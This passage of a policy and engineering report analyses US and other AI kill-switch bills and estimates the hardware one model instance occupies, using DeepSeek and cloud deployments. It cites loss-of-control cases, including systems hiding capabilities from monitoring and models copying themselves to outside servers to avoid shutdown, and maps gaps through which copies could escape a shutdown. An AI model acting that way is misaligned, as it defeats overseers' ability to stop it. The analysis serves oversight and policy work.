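- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
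- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate and may require the company to use any of the four required abilities. The company must then preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal. Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

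After the company confirms compliance, the Secretary must verify it through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is a stronger check than most of the reporting proposals contain, but the auditor would need a list of every place the model had been running. No clause requires the company to keep such a list, so the auditor would have to reconstruct it from the company's own control-plane records.

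A further clause weakens the check. A company does not count as having violated the section if it corrects a minor violation, or a technical defect that caused a violation, within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders. If a company confirms a shutdown and an inspector later finds a forgotten replica serving an internal tool, the company could call this a technical defect and claim 30 days to fix it, even if that replica was causing the emergency.

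### Copies, derivatives and internal models

The duty to stop inference applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". If the technology is the model, the duty covers every copy, but a company can stop only the copies it can reach. The bill lists a model getting hold of its own weights as an example of loss of control, which is grounds for an order, but none of the required abilities deals with a copy already running on someone else's servers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whose statement of support appears in the sponsors' release, cites controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. The bill's main duties do not clearly cover this risk, though it is one of the strongest reasons for having such a law.

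The bill does not specify whether the cost of developing a model counts towards the cost of its derivatives. Suppose a customer spends $50,000 fine-tuning a model that cost $300 million to develop. If the $300 million counts, the new version is a covered technology. Otherwise, it is far below the threshold. The same question arises when a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one.

Standby systems appear only in the clause about moving operations to a "backup system". The drafters presumably meant a different product that would keep a hospital or a power grid working. But many operators would also call a standby copy of the same model a backup system, and switching to that copy would restart the model the order had stopped.

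Whether models used only inside a company are covered depends on how one reads the definitions. A laboratory that sells no access to any model is not a covered entity. A laboratory that earns billions from one model while testing a more powerful one internally is already a covered entity, and the internal model, if it cost enough, is arguably "a covered technology". The company's lawyers could reply that the definition ties the revenue and the third-party access to "such technology", so each model has to qualify separately. The question matters because a new model is usually used only internally for its first weeks.

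It is similarly unclear whether the bill would cover the incident that prompted it. Covered incidents exclude events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke out. The sponsors, whose release presents the bill as a response to that break-in, could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's systems. The definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, but "other structured testing" has no such requirement.

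The bill probably does not cover models with openly published weights, because offering a file for download is not clearly a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and the publisher may earn little from it. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), Lieu pointed to advanced closed-weight models to argue that the bill is urgent.

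### The bill's progress to December 2026

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The Indian Express, in *What is a kill switch* (2026), described it as stalled in September. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the session after the November elections, according to the same article. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, it lapses and someone must introduce it again.

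Its chances may be better then, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

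### California's definition of a full shutdown

California's legislature had written a clearer definition two years earlier in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies and fine-tuned versions up to a certain size.

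At the invented firm, this definition clearly includes all three replicas, any internal test copy and any fine-tuned version the firm hosts for a customer. The two stored backups are harder to classify because a stored file is not operating. The duty does not cover a copy that somebody else has downloaded and runs independently, because the developer does not control it. An early version of the bill went further and referred to all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices in a person's custody, control or possession, including rented ones. That wording came closer to naming hardware than any of the federal bills does.

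SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company knows which machines each customer rents, even if it does not know which models run on them, so the unit here was the customer's rented hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent duty and would apply to a cloud company only if the company were itself a covered entity.

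Newsom has since moved towards the idea he rejected. On 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to draft safety guidance for the state and to consider a kill switch as one of the options, according to The Indian Express.

### Other units in other texts

The EU AI Act uses terms from product law. The European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Customers cannot return a hosted model, so recall would presumably mean that the provider disables it. Because these measures apply to what is on the market, it is doubtful that they would oblige a provider to stop replicas that only its own staff use. The Act also requires makers of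 high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, and the unit to be stopped under that rule is one system in use.

In the summer of 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, including employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled access for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. The government did not publish the order's legal basis. Lawfare considers the export-control rules most likely, because they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order defined its scope by users and did not specify a number of instances or any machines. This shows that a government can shut down a service without defining a hardware unit if the operator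 cooperates, but that an order covering only some users may have to be carried out by disabling the whole model.

Several other American bills from 2026 use different units. The Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its unit is a company's development activity, so an order to stop might not prevent the company from running a finished model. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a new agency oversee the destruction of superintelligent systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. This would be much harder than the preservation Lieu's bill requires, because the agency would have to find every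 copy.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would operate. Kennedy told the Senate that a kill switch is "basically an emergency shut-off", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*, and he called his bill imperfect but necessary. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his objection that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The question is partly about which unit needs the switch, the underlying model or each application.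 Doctors would have nothing to build if the switch belongs to the model, but they may lose their software when somebody uses it. If every application needs its own switch, thousands of firms would have to build one.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, would use the agent as the unit for both counting and stopping. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for organisations that have AI agents running on their networks. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026) lists what the standards would cover, including a continuous inventory of agents and a way to revoke any agent's access at any time. The standards would have to settle whether the research agent with its 40 sub-agents is one entry in the inventory or 41. Revoking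 its access would protect the network it was working on, but the model behind it would continue to serve other users.

Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The article also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only with a valid licence. Under that proposal, the unit of shutdown would be the chip, whatever model it was running.

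British ministers have no equivalent law for AI. UK export controls could cover some AI, according to Mondaq, but mainly to stop technology from leaving the country. An MP proposed an amendment to pending legislation as a safeguard against superintelligent AI escaping human control. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

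### Would a mandate help?

The sponsors mainly argue that no law currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of stopping them. They add that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic because it had no suitable power. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted in their release, argues that developers able to stop their agents will deploy them faster and win more customers, just as brakes allow cars to go fast. The point about legal authority is the strongest of these. The Anthropic order went further than its own terms because the government had only an export law to use.

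Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in Lawfare that it is dangerously unclear who would use proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). This criticism is only partly fair to Lieu's bill. They are right that the bill is unclear about what gets shut off, but it does name the official who may give an order. It also lists the incidents that justify one, though "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe many ordinary malfunctions.

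Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a mandate would help at all. He told Reason, for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects a legal minimum to become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet but don't exceed, and he fears that officials could abuse a switch over a communications technology. His point about speed is plausible for an attack that lasts hours, since the Secretary must first consult two other officials and determine that an incident has occurred. It applies less to the abilities that companies would have to maintain, because they could use those without waiting for an order. The false baseline is a more serious concern when the law leaves its terms undefined, because a company could then treat blocking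 its public interface as its shutdown capability.

An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip on security grounds. The US National Security Agency developed that encryption device in 1993 with guaranteed government access, and researchers found an exploitable flaw in it a year later. The article concedes that the analogy has limits. One large difference is that the bill gives Homeland Security no access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency explains in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A company running a model in its own data centres can already switch it off, so the bill adds only a modest risk there. The risk would be greater if companies had to build remote shutdown into software that runs on customers' machines.

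Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks bills are wrong to target models. His *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* focuses instead on the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it memory, tools and instructions. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and if it loses its connection to one company's model, it can connect to another's. The agent would then keep running even if every instance of the first model were stopped. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. This is too strong as a general rule, because many dangerous tasks may need abilities that only one or two models have. But an order to one covered entity can stop only that entity's models, and a rogue agent may not depend on them.

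### Is it better to leave the unit to the developer?

A defender of Lieu's bill could argue that it deliberately leaves out the hardware. The developer knows its own systems and would carry out any order itself. A definition fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. Defining the unit as a server holding a full set of weights, for instance, would fit poorly with services that split one answer between separate pools of machines. An emergency order can also specify what to stop in each case. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, gives this view some support in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She reads the bill as placing the main burden on the developers of frontier models, because the ability to stop has to exist in the model before anyone can build it into the systems on top.

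The defence is convincing about methods, because it doesn't matter to the public whether a company stops a model by cutting network routes, ending processes or turning off servers. But a rule that leaves the method open needs to define the result, and this one doesn't. The annual updates cover only the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". The Secretary could define the other terms in the rule on shutdown abilities, but the only standards the bill calls for on how to shut a system down are voluntary. They are due 180 days after enactment, while the binding rule is due after 90.

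Tailoring each order to the emergency would not solve the problem either, because companies have to build the ability to comply before anyone knows what an order will specify. The Secretary would also be choosing what to stop without a record of where the model runs. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thinks kill switches may need to be mandatory, told the BBC that the technical requirements and the means of verification still need debate.

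Legislators can define a shutdown by its result without specifying hardware, as SB 1047 did with a three-part test for what must no longer be operating. If two companies received the same shutdown order under Lieu's bill, one could leave its replicas idle with the weights loaded, the other could empty the memory and block every restart, and both could confirm that they had complied. An auditor could not determine from the bill which company was right.

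## Engineering calculations of the hardware one instance occupies

The shutdown laws leave companies to work out which machines a model runs on. Among the reporting rules, only MIRI's draft has a limit low enough for the amount of hardware one instance occupies to matter. Anyone can calculate that amount for a model with published weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its weights and has described how it serves them, so readers can compare the minimum hardware its models need with the hardware operators actually use.

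### Memory sets the minimum

Since the weights and the KV cache of open requests share accelerator memory, the minimum number of chips is:

(parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + the software's working space) ÷ memory per chip

The result rounds up to a whole chip, and in practice to a whole server, because GPUs in one server exchange data much faster than GPUs in different servers (Aleph Alpha, *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, 2025).

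DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. In an 8-bit format each takes one byte, so the weights come to 671 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need nine H100s (671 ÷ 80 = 8.4). A standard server with eight H100s is 31 GB short. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 457 GB for everything else.

The number of requests that fit in those 457 GB depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's cache at about 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A request that fills a 128K-token context would therefore take about 9 GB with V3 and 68 GB with Llama, so the space would hold 49 such requests with V3 or six with Llama. Both counts are upper limits, because the serving software takes up some of the space and some ways of dividing a model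 over several chips store the same cache more than once. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the team behind the open-source serving software SGLang, describes a layout that avoids this duplication.

The invented firm could therefore run three replicas of V3 if its chips were H200s, one on each eight-accelerator server. With H100s, each replica would need two servers, so the firm could run only one and would have a server left over.

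### Why the unused experts take up memory too

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

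Counting only those 37 billion parameters, which would fit on one H100, would understate the hardware an instance needs. The model chooses experts again at every layer and for every token, so the operator can't know in advance which ones to load. If the choices were random and even, one token would use about 3 per cent of a layer's experts, but a batch of 100 tokens from different users would use about 96 per cent. Real choices are uneven, and LMSYS found that a small group of experts handles a large share of the tokens. But an operator who left out the rarely used experts would be serving a different model.

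The formula's "minimum footprint" is the minimum for serving many people at a reasonable speed. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete V3 on a server with a consumer GPU, at a cost of about $10,000, and produces nearly 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person. No consumer GPU holds 671 GB, so most of the weights must stay in the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

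### Why operators use more than the minimum

Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode needs a lot of memory. According to LMSYS, when the same chips do both, new prompts keep interrupting answers in progress, and chips that must work in step wait for each other when one is processing a prompt and another is generating an answer. Large services avoid this by running prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. The decode group first reserves memory for a request. The prefill group then reads the prompt, computes the KV cache and sends it to the decode group, which writes the answer.

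Each group needs its own copy of the weights, so the split at least doubles the minimum hardware. The groups may also use different chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a deployment on the H20, an NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market with plenty of memory but little computing power. The deployment reads prompts on 96 GB H20s and writes answers on 141 GB H20s, because the chips that write answers must keep the cache of every open request until its answer is finished.

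A second reason for large groups is specific to mixture-of-experts models. A chip has to fetch an expert's weights from memory whether it then processes one token or two hundred, so each expert should get many tokens at once. But each of V3's experts gets on average only one token in 32. The technical report gives the usual batch per expert in decoding as up to 256 tokens, and reaching 256 would take 8,192 simultaneous requests. At the average cache length in DeepSeek's own service, about 5,000 tokens, the caches alone would need about 2.9 TB, while the eight H200s had 0.46 TB to spare.

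Spreading the experts over more chips solves both problems. One expert takes about 2.6 GB across all its layers, based on the dimensions in the technical report. A chip that holds one or two experts instead of dozens has most of its memory free for requests. However, this increases traffic between servers, since every token must travel to the chips that hold its experts.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 8 accelerators or 352

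Published descriptions of V3 deployments differ enormously in size.

| Deployment of DeepSeek-V3 | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| One server of H200s | 8 |
| Two servers of H100s | 16 |
| LMSYS's replication | 32 for prefill, 72 for decode (in a cluster of 96) |
| DeepSeek's service in early 2025 | 32 for prefill, 144 for decode |
| DeepSeek's 2024 report | 32 for prefill, 320 for decode |

The first row follows from the arithmetic, and LMSYS mentions eight H200s as a "modest setup" for gathering data before building something larger. The second row is the baseline in LMSYS's experiment, which ran six independent copies on 16 H100s each.

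The 96 in the third row is the number of H100s in LMSYS's cluster, which had 12 servers with eight each. LMSYS tested prefill on four servers (32 GPUs) and decode on nine (72 GPUs). The total of 13 exceeds the 12 available because the two tests ran separately, each on the assumption that the other phase had unlimited resources. The experiment did not run a complete service with 32 GPUs for prefill and 72 for decode.

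For DeepSeek's own service, a repost by the cloud company Atlas Cloud gives units of four servers for prefill and 18 for decode, with eight GPUs in each server. LMSYS also lists 18 decode servers for DeepSeek, though both probably go back to the same DeepSeek overview. Traffic figures offer a partial check. According to the translation in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the service for V3 and its sister model R1 took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in 24 hours, on an average of 226.75 servers. It gives average speeds of 73,700 tokens a second for prefill and 14,800 for decode, and attributes them to each H800 (the Chinese-market version of the H100). LMSYS's comparison gives 14,800 per server. The arithmetic supports LMSYS:

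- Prefill: 608 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 73,700 = 95.5 servers
- Decode: 168 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 14,800 = 131.4 servers

The sum is 226.9, almost exactly the reported average. If the speeds were per chip, 28 servers would have been enough.

The average of 131 decode servers makes about seven decode units, and the 95 prefill servers make about 24 prefill units, or more than three for each decode unit. If an inspector assigned each decode unit its share of the prefill machines, one working deployment would come to about 250 accelerators, rather than the 176 in one prefill unit (32) plus one decode unit (144).

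The technical report calls its groups of 32 and 320 GPUs the "minimum deployment unit", but those sizes were chosen for efficiency, and 8 GPUs can hold the model. A regulator who took "minimum" literally would count 352 GPUs, 44 times the number needed to hold the model.

Large groups also do not fit neatly into the definition of an instance as one complete set of weights. In the 320-chip decode unit, each chip holds a single expert from each layer, and 64 of the chips hold duplicates of busy experts and copies of the shared one. The attention weights, a much smaller part of the model, exist in 80 copies, one for every four chips. An inspector counting complete sets would therefore find 80 sets of attention weights and a little over one set of the rest. DeepSeek also changes which experts have duplicates, for example every ten minutes. The group still works as one unit, and operators know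 its boundary because they configure it, but nobody could find that boundary by examining one server.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the treaty's two limits

V4-Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a set of deployment instructions for the current version, gives the size of the weights file as about 832 GiB. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the equivalent page for another serving program, gives about 893 GB. These are the same size, because a GiB is 7 per cent larger than a GB, so a legal limit should specify GB or GiB. Another line on vLLM's page lists 960 GB, which would also fit on eight H200s.

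The table applies MIRI's two limits, 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB of memory, to sets of chips that could run V4-Pro. It uses nominal memory sizes of 80 GB for the H100, 141 GB for the H200 and the larger-memory version of the H20, and 180 GB for the B200, which some specifications list at 192 GB. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 counts as about 2.27 H100-equivalents and an H20 as about 0.15.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory | Left after 893 GB of weights | Over 16? | Over 1,280 GB? |
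|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB | 235 GB | No | No |
| 16 H100 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB | 387 GB | No, equal | No, equal |
| 16 H200 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 16 × 141 = 2,256 GB | 1,363 GB | No, equal | Yes |
| 16 H20 | 16 × 0.15 = 2.4 | 16 × 141 = 2,256 GB | 1,363 GB | No | Yes |
| 8 B200 | 8 × 2.27 = 18.2 | 8 × 180 = 1,440 GB | 547 GB | Yes | Yes |

An owner's choice of chips can thus put one instance of the same model below both limits, exactly on both, above one, or above both. Operators can use the configuration in the first row today, since NVIDIA and vLLM both publish instructions for running V4-Pro on eight H200s. The second row rests only on arithmetic, because neither page gives instructions for H100s.

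The H20 row shows the effect of the memory limit. Before the amendment, an operator could have put 106 H20s in one room, with enough memory for more than a dozen copies of V4-Pro, and stayed below 16 H100-equivalents.

For inference, a memory limit effectively limits model size. An instance with more than 1,280 GB of weights in accelerator memory always exceeds the limit, whatever chips it uses. That much memory holds 640 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 1.28 trillion at 8 bits, or about 2.3 trillion at V4-Pro's average of roughly 4.5 bits. An unregistered site could therefore run a model about 25 times larger than the largest Rahman thinks it could train.

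### Neighbours count too

The table treats each set of chips separately, but MIRI's co-location clause counts all the chips in a building together, whoever owns them. Eight H200s in a building with no other AI chips fall outside the definition because their memory is 152 GB below the limit. Adding two H100s anywhere in the building would add 160 GB and make the ten chips a covered cluster, even if the H100s belonged to another company and did unrelated work.

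This makes sense if the aim is to find places where someone could train a model, because an operator could connect the neighbouring machines. But MIRI's limit therefore does not measure the instance. An official could use the list of registered clusters to find out where to ask about instances of V4-Pro, but not to determine how many exist.

### Room for long requests

The eight H200s can hold V4-Pro, but published setups differ in how much room they leave for cache. The model accepts requests of up to about a million tokens. NVIDIA says its configurations have room for roughly 3.1 million tokens of cache, or about three requests of maximum length. vLLM's published setup limits requests on H200s to 800,000 tokens because its layout copies some of the weights onto every chip. In LMSYS's 2026 tests, eight H20s with the same total memory could hold only one request of a million tokens. These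 setups run the same model with the same total memory, but their capacities differ because they divide the weights and the cache differently.

Adding a second server doubles the memory from 1,128 to 2,256 GB but increases the space left for requests almost sixfold, because the weights take up 893 GB whether there are eight chips or sixteen. On 16 H20s, LMSYS's layout for fast answers accepted four requests of a million tokens each at once. Its layout for high volume accepted 32 such requests on the same number of chips, and 128 on 32 chips. LMSYS kept the one-server version as a benchmark for speed and recommends two or four servers for real traffic.

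Prefill, the stage that reads the prompt, needs additional machines. LMSYS used 16 chips for short prompts and 32 for long ones. A complete deployment for long documents, with 32 chips in each group, uses eight times as many accelerators as the minimum. It would still count as fewer than ten H100-equivalents.

### One instance is not one agent

Throughput figures show how many people or agents share an instance. DeepSeek's decode servers produced about 14,800 tokens a second each, and a typical answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens a second. Each server was therefore writing around 700 answers at a time, and an 18-server decode unit about 12,700. In LMSYS's 2025 test of V3, each of the 72 decode chips worked on 256 requests, so the group handled 18,432 at once, and each request received about 11 tokens a second.

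At the other extreme, NVIDIA tested V4-Pro on a server with eight H200s, which handled four agent sessions at about 52 tokens a second each. The sessions had prompts of about 64,000 tokens. NVIDIA required at least 50 tokens a second per user, and a lower minimum would let the same chips serve more users.

The hypothetical customer's research agent has 40 sub-agents. At NVIDIA's rate, they would occupy ten servers, or ten instances. They would use about 0.3 per cent of the capacity of one of DeepSeek's decode units, which writes answers at less than half the speed. So a report of "ten instances" could describe one customer's project or a service with more than 100,000 simultaneous users. The number of instances is informative only when the report also gives the model, the number and type of chips, and how fast the service answers.

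H100-equivalents do not fix this either. LMSYS measured a peak of 271 tokens a second for a single request to V4-Pro on eight H20s, against a published 383.7 on NVIDIA's much newer B300. In the number formats used, the B300 has about 46 times the H20's computing power, but it was only 1.4 times as fast. Decode is memory-bound, and the B300 reads its memory only 1.67 times as fast. The comparison favors the H20 somewhat because it runs one request at a time, which leaves most of the B300's arithmetic capacity idle.

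Software improvements also change how many users a chip can serve, so a conversion from chips to users would go out of date within months. With short prompts, LMSYS raised V4-Pro's output on the same H20s from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip by changing the serving software and compressing the weights. SemiAnalysis, which tracks inference performance, describes thousands of hours of engineering work on V4 across two serving programs after the model's release.

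### Compression and new chips

The number of bytes per parameter is the part of the formula that an operator can change most easily. For the weights of V3 alone, the minimum number of chips would be:

| Bits per parameter | Weights | H100s | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 17 | 10 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3, but its file is only a third larger because DeepSeek releases the experts in a 4-bit format. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to how much hardware an instance occupies, and a reporting rule would work better if it used file size.

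Compression can make a model's answers worse, and the evidence that it did no harm here is weak. LMSYS's compressed setup correctly answered 95.5 per cent of 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and vLLM's page lists about the same score for V4-Pro on AMD chips. Strong models answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, so these scores probably wouldn't show a loss of ability on harder tasks.

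Smaller weights don't always mean fewer chips. LMSYS kept its layout of 16 chips across two servers and used the saved memory to accept more requests. The smaller weights increased the room for cache by a factor of 4.5, and storing part of the cache more compactly brought the total to ten times the original.

Newer chips have more memory, so the same model needs fewer of them. AMD's MI355X has 288 GB. Four would hold V4-Pro with 259 GB to spare, though vLLM's page only describes setups with eight. Those four would count as about ten H100-equivalents, below both of MIRI's limits. The weights alone need twelve H100s but only four MI355Xs, while the number of gigabytes they need is the same on both. Memory is therefore the hardware measure that stays most closely tied to the model as chips improve.

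Hardware makers are also selling larger units. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs with connections fast enough for them to work almost like one machine. Zhao and colleagues calculate how connection speed limits mixture-of-experts models. They assume that each chip works on 32 tokens at a time and exchanges each one with nine experts, which means moving about 6 MB per layer. Over a common 400 Gbit/s network, this takes 121 microseconds. With two batches taking turns and 61 layers, producing one token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 67 tokens a second. At the rack's internal speed, the limit would be about 1,200. Nobody had tested the second figure, and it leaves out much of what slows real systems down. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports a measured improvement in total output, with 13,386 tokens a second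 per GPU in decode for V3 and R1, which is 4.8 times its result with H100s.

An operator who buys such racks has a good reason to treat one rack as one deployment. Each rack has about 13,500 GB of memory and about 180 H100-equivalents, more than ten times both limits. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* gives the rack as an example of a covered chip cluster. But software can divide a rack into several instances. NVIDIA's instructions are for running V4-Pro on eight GB200 GPUs, so one rack could hold nine instances. According to vLLM's page, eight is the practical minimum in these racks because the GPUs come in trays of four and one tray is too small for the weights.

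### Closed models

These calculations all start from a published file, but the developers of most leading American models do not disclose the number of parameters, the format, or how many chips one deployment uses.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes that data centres divide their machines into "pods" just large enough to serve models of a fixed maximum size with reasonable efficiency. A pod is close to the hardware one instance occupies, and few governance proposals are built around such a unit. For a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, Lucid suggests one 72-GPU rack. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take 6 TB of the rack's memory and leave about 7 TB for requests.

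The calculation is sound if the model has 6 trillion parameters, but that number is an outside estimate. If it could be wrong by a factor of two either way, and the format could be anything from 4 to 16 bits, the weights would take between 1.5 and 24 TB, and the minimum would be somewhere between 11 and 171 H200s. That range is far too wide for counting instances, but even 1.5 TB exceeds MIRI's memory limit. An authority can use rough estimates to determine which side of a distant threshold a model is on. For closer thresholds, it would need the developer to disclose the file size and the number of chips in each deployment.

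Even with those figures, the formula gives only what a set of chips could hold. Eight H200s may be running V4-Pro, running five small models, training something or idle. To find out which, someone has to check the software's records or measure what the machines are doing.

### What the minimum means for a shutdown

A report would naturally describe the serving footprint, since the operator has configured it and it determines how many people the service reaches. For a shutdown, the minimum footprint matters more, because it is the least hardware the operator needs to bring the model back.

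DeepSeek's 2024 report describes a deployment on 352 H800s of 80 GB each. An order that stopped 95 per cent of them would end nearly all of the service, but 17 chips would remain. Sixteen are enough to hold V3 at 8 bits, or eight if the operator compressed the weights to 4 bits. The remaining chips could not keep running the model as they were, because each would hold only a fraction of the experts. Someone would have to load a complete set of weights from storage and start the software with different settings. NVIDIA's instructions for V4-Pro allow 15 to 20 minutes for loading the weights for the first time on H200s, and several hours on GB200s.

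## Running replicas in cloud services and who could count them

A large service runs many replicas of a model at once, and their number and location can change within hours. Cloud companies describe some of this in customer documentation, which is good evidence of how live services behave because customers build their own systems around it. However, the documentation covers only what customers need to know, and none of the documents below gives a number of replicas.

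### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic described its service in unusual detail in September 2025, after three bugs had made its Claude models answer badly for several weeks. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company sells access through its own programming interface, Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's service for renting AI models) and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each model occupies "tens of chips or more".

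An official who asked for the number of Claude Sonnet 4 instances would therefore receive a total that combines different kinds of instances. An instance on TPUs may use a different number of chips from one on GPUs, and Anthropic's account does not give the exact number of chips per instance for any platform.

The instances also behaved differently, although Anthropic wants users to get answers of the same quality on every platform. A bug in the compiler that translates the model's code for TPUs sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word, and it could affect only requests that ran on TPUs. Some replicas of a model can therefore malfunction while others don't, so an authority investigating an incident would need to know which group of machines had served the affected users.

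Another bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic kept one pool of servers for ordinary Sonnet 4 requests and another for prompts of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong pool. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which divides traffic among servers, and two days later the misrouted share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. The router tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly. The bug affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and almost none on Vertex AI.

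Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, after complaints had mounted. For weeks it did not know that the wrong servers were handling some users' requests, although it had full access to its own systems and may well have had an exact inventory of its servers. The episode suggests that an operator's reports about what hardware it has will be more reliable than its reports about which hardware served whom.

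### Requests that cross borders

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, groups its data centres into Regions. A customer sends a request to one Region, but if the customer uses cross-Region inference, AWS may process it in another. A geographic profile keeps the request inside an area such as the United States or the EU. A global profile lets it go to any commercial Region that supports the model, at a discount of about 10 per cent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced the global option for that model. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes a US profile with three possible destinations and explains that routing depends on user traffic, demand and resource use.

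AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* shows the log entry for one such request. On 7 October 2025 a customer called Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the Zurich Region, and machines in Spain produced the answer. The profile allowed seven destinations, each in a different country. The Spanish Region held the prompt and the answer only in memory, and the customer's log stayed in Zurich.

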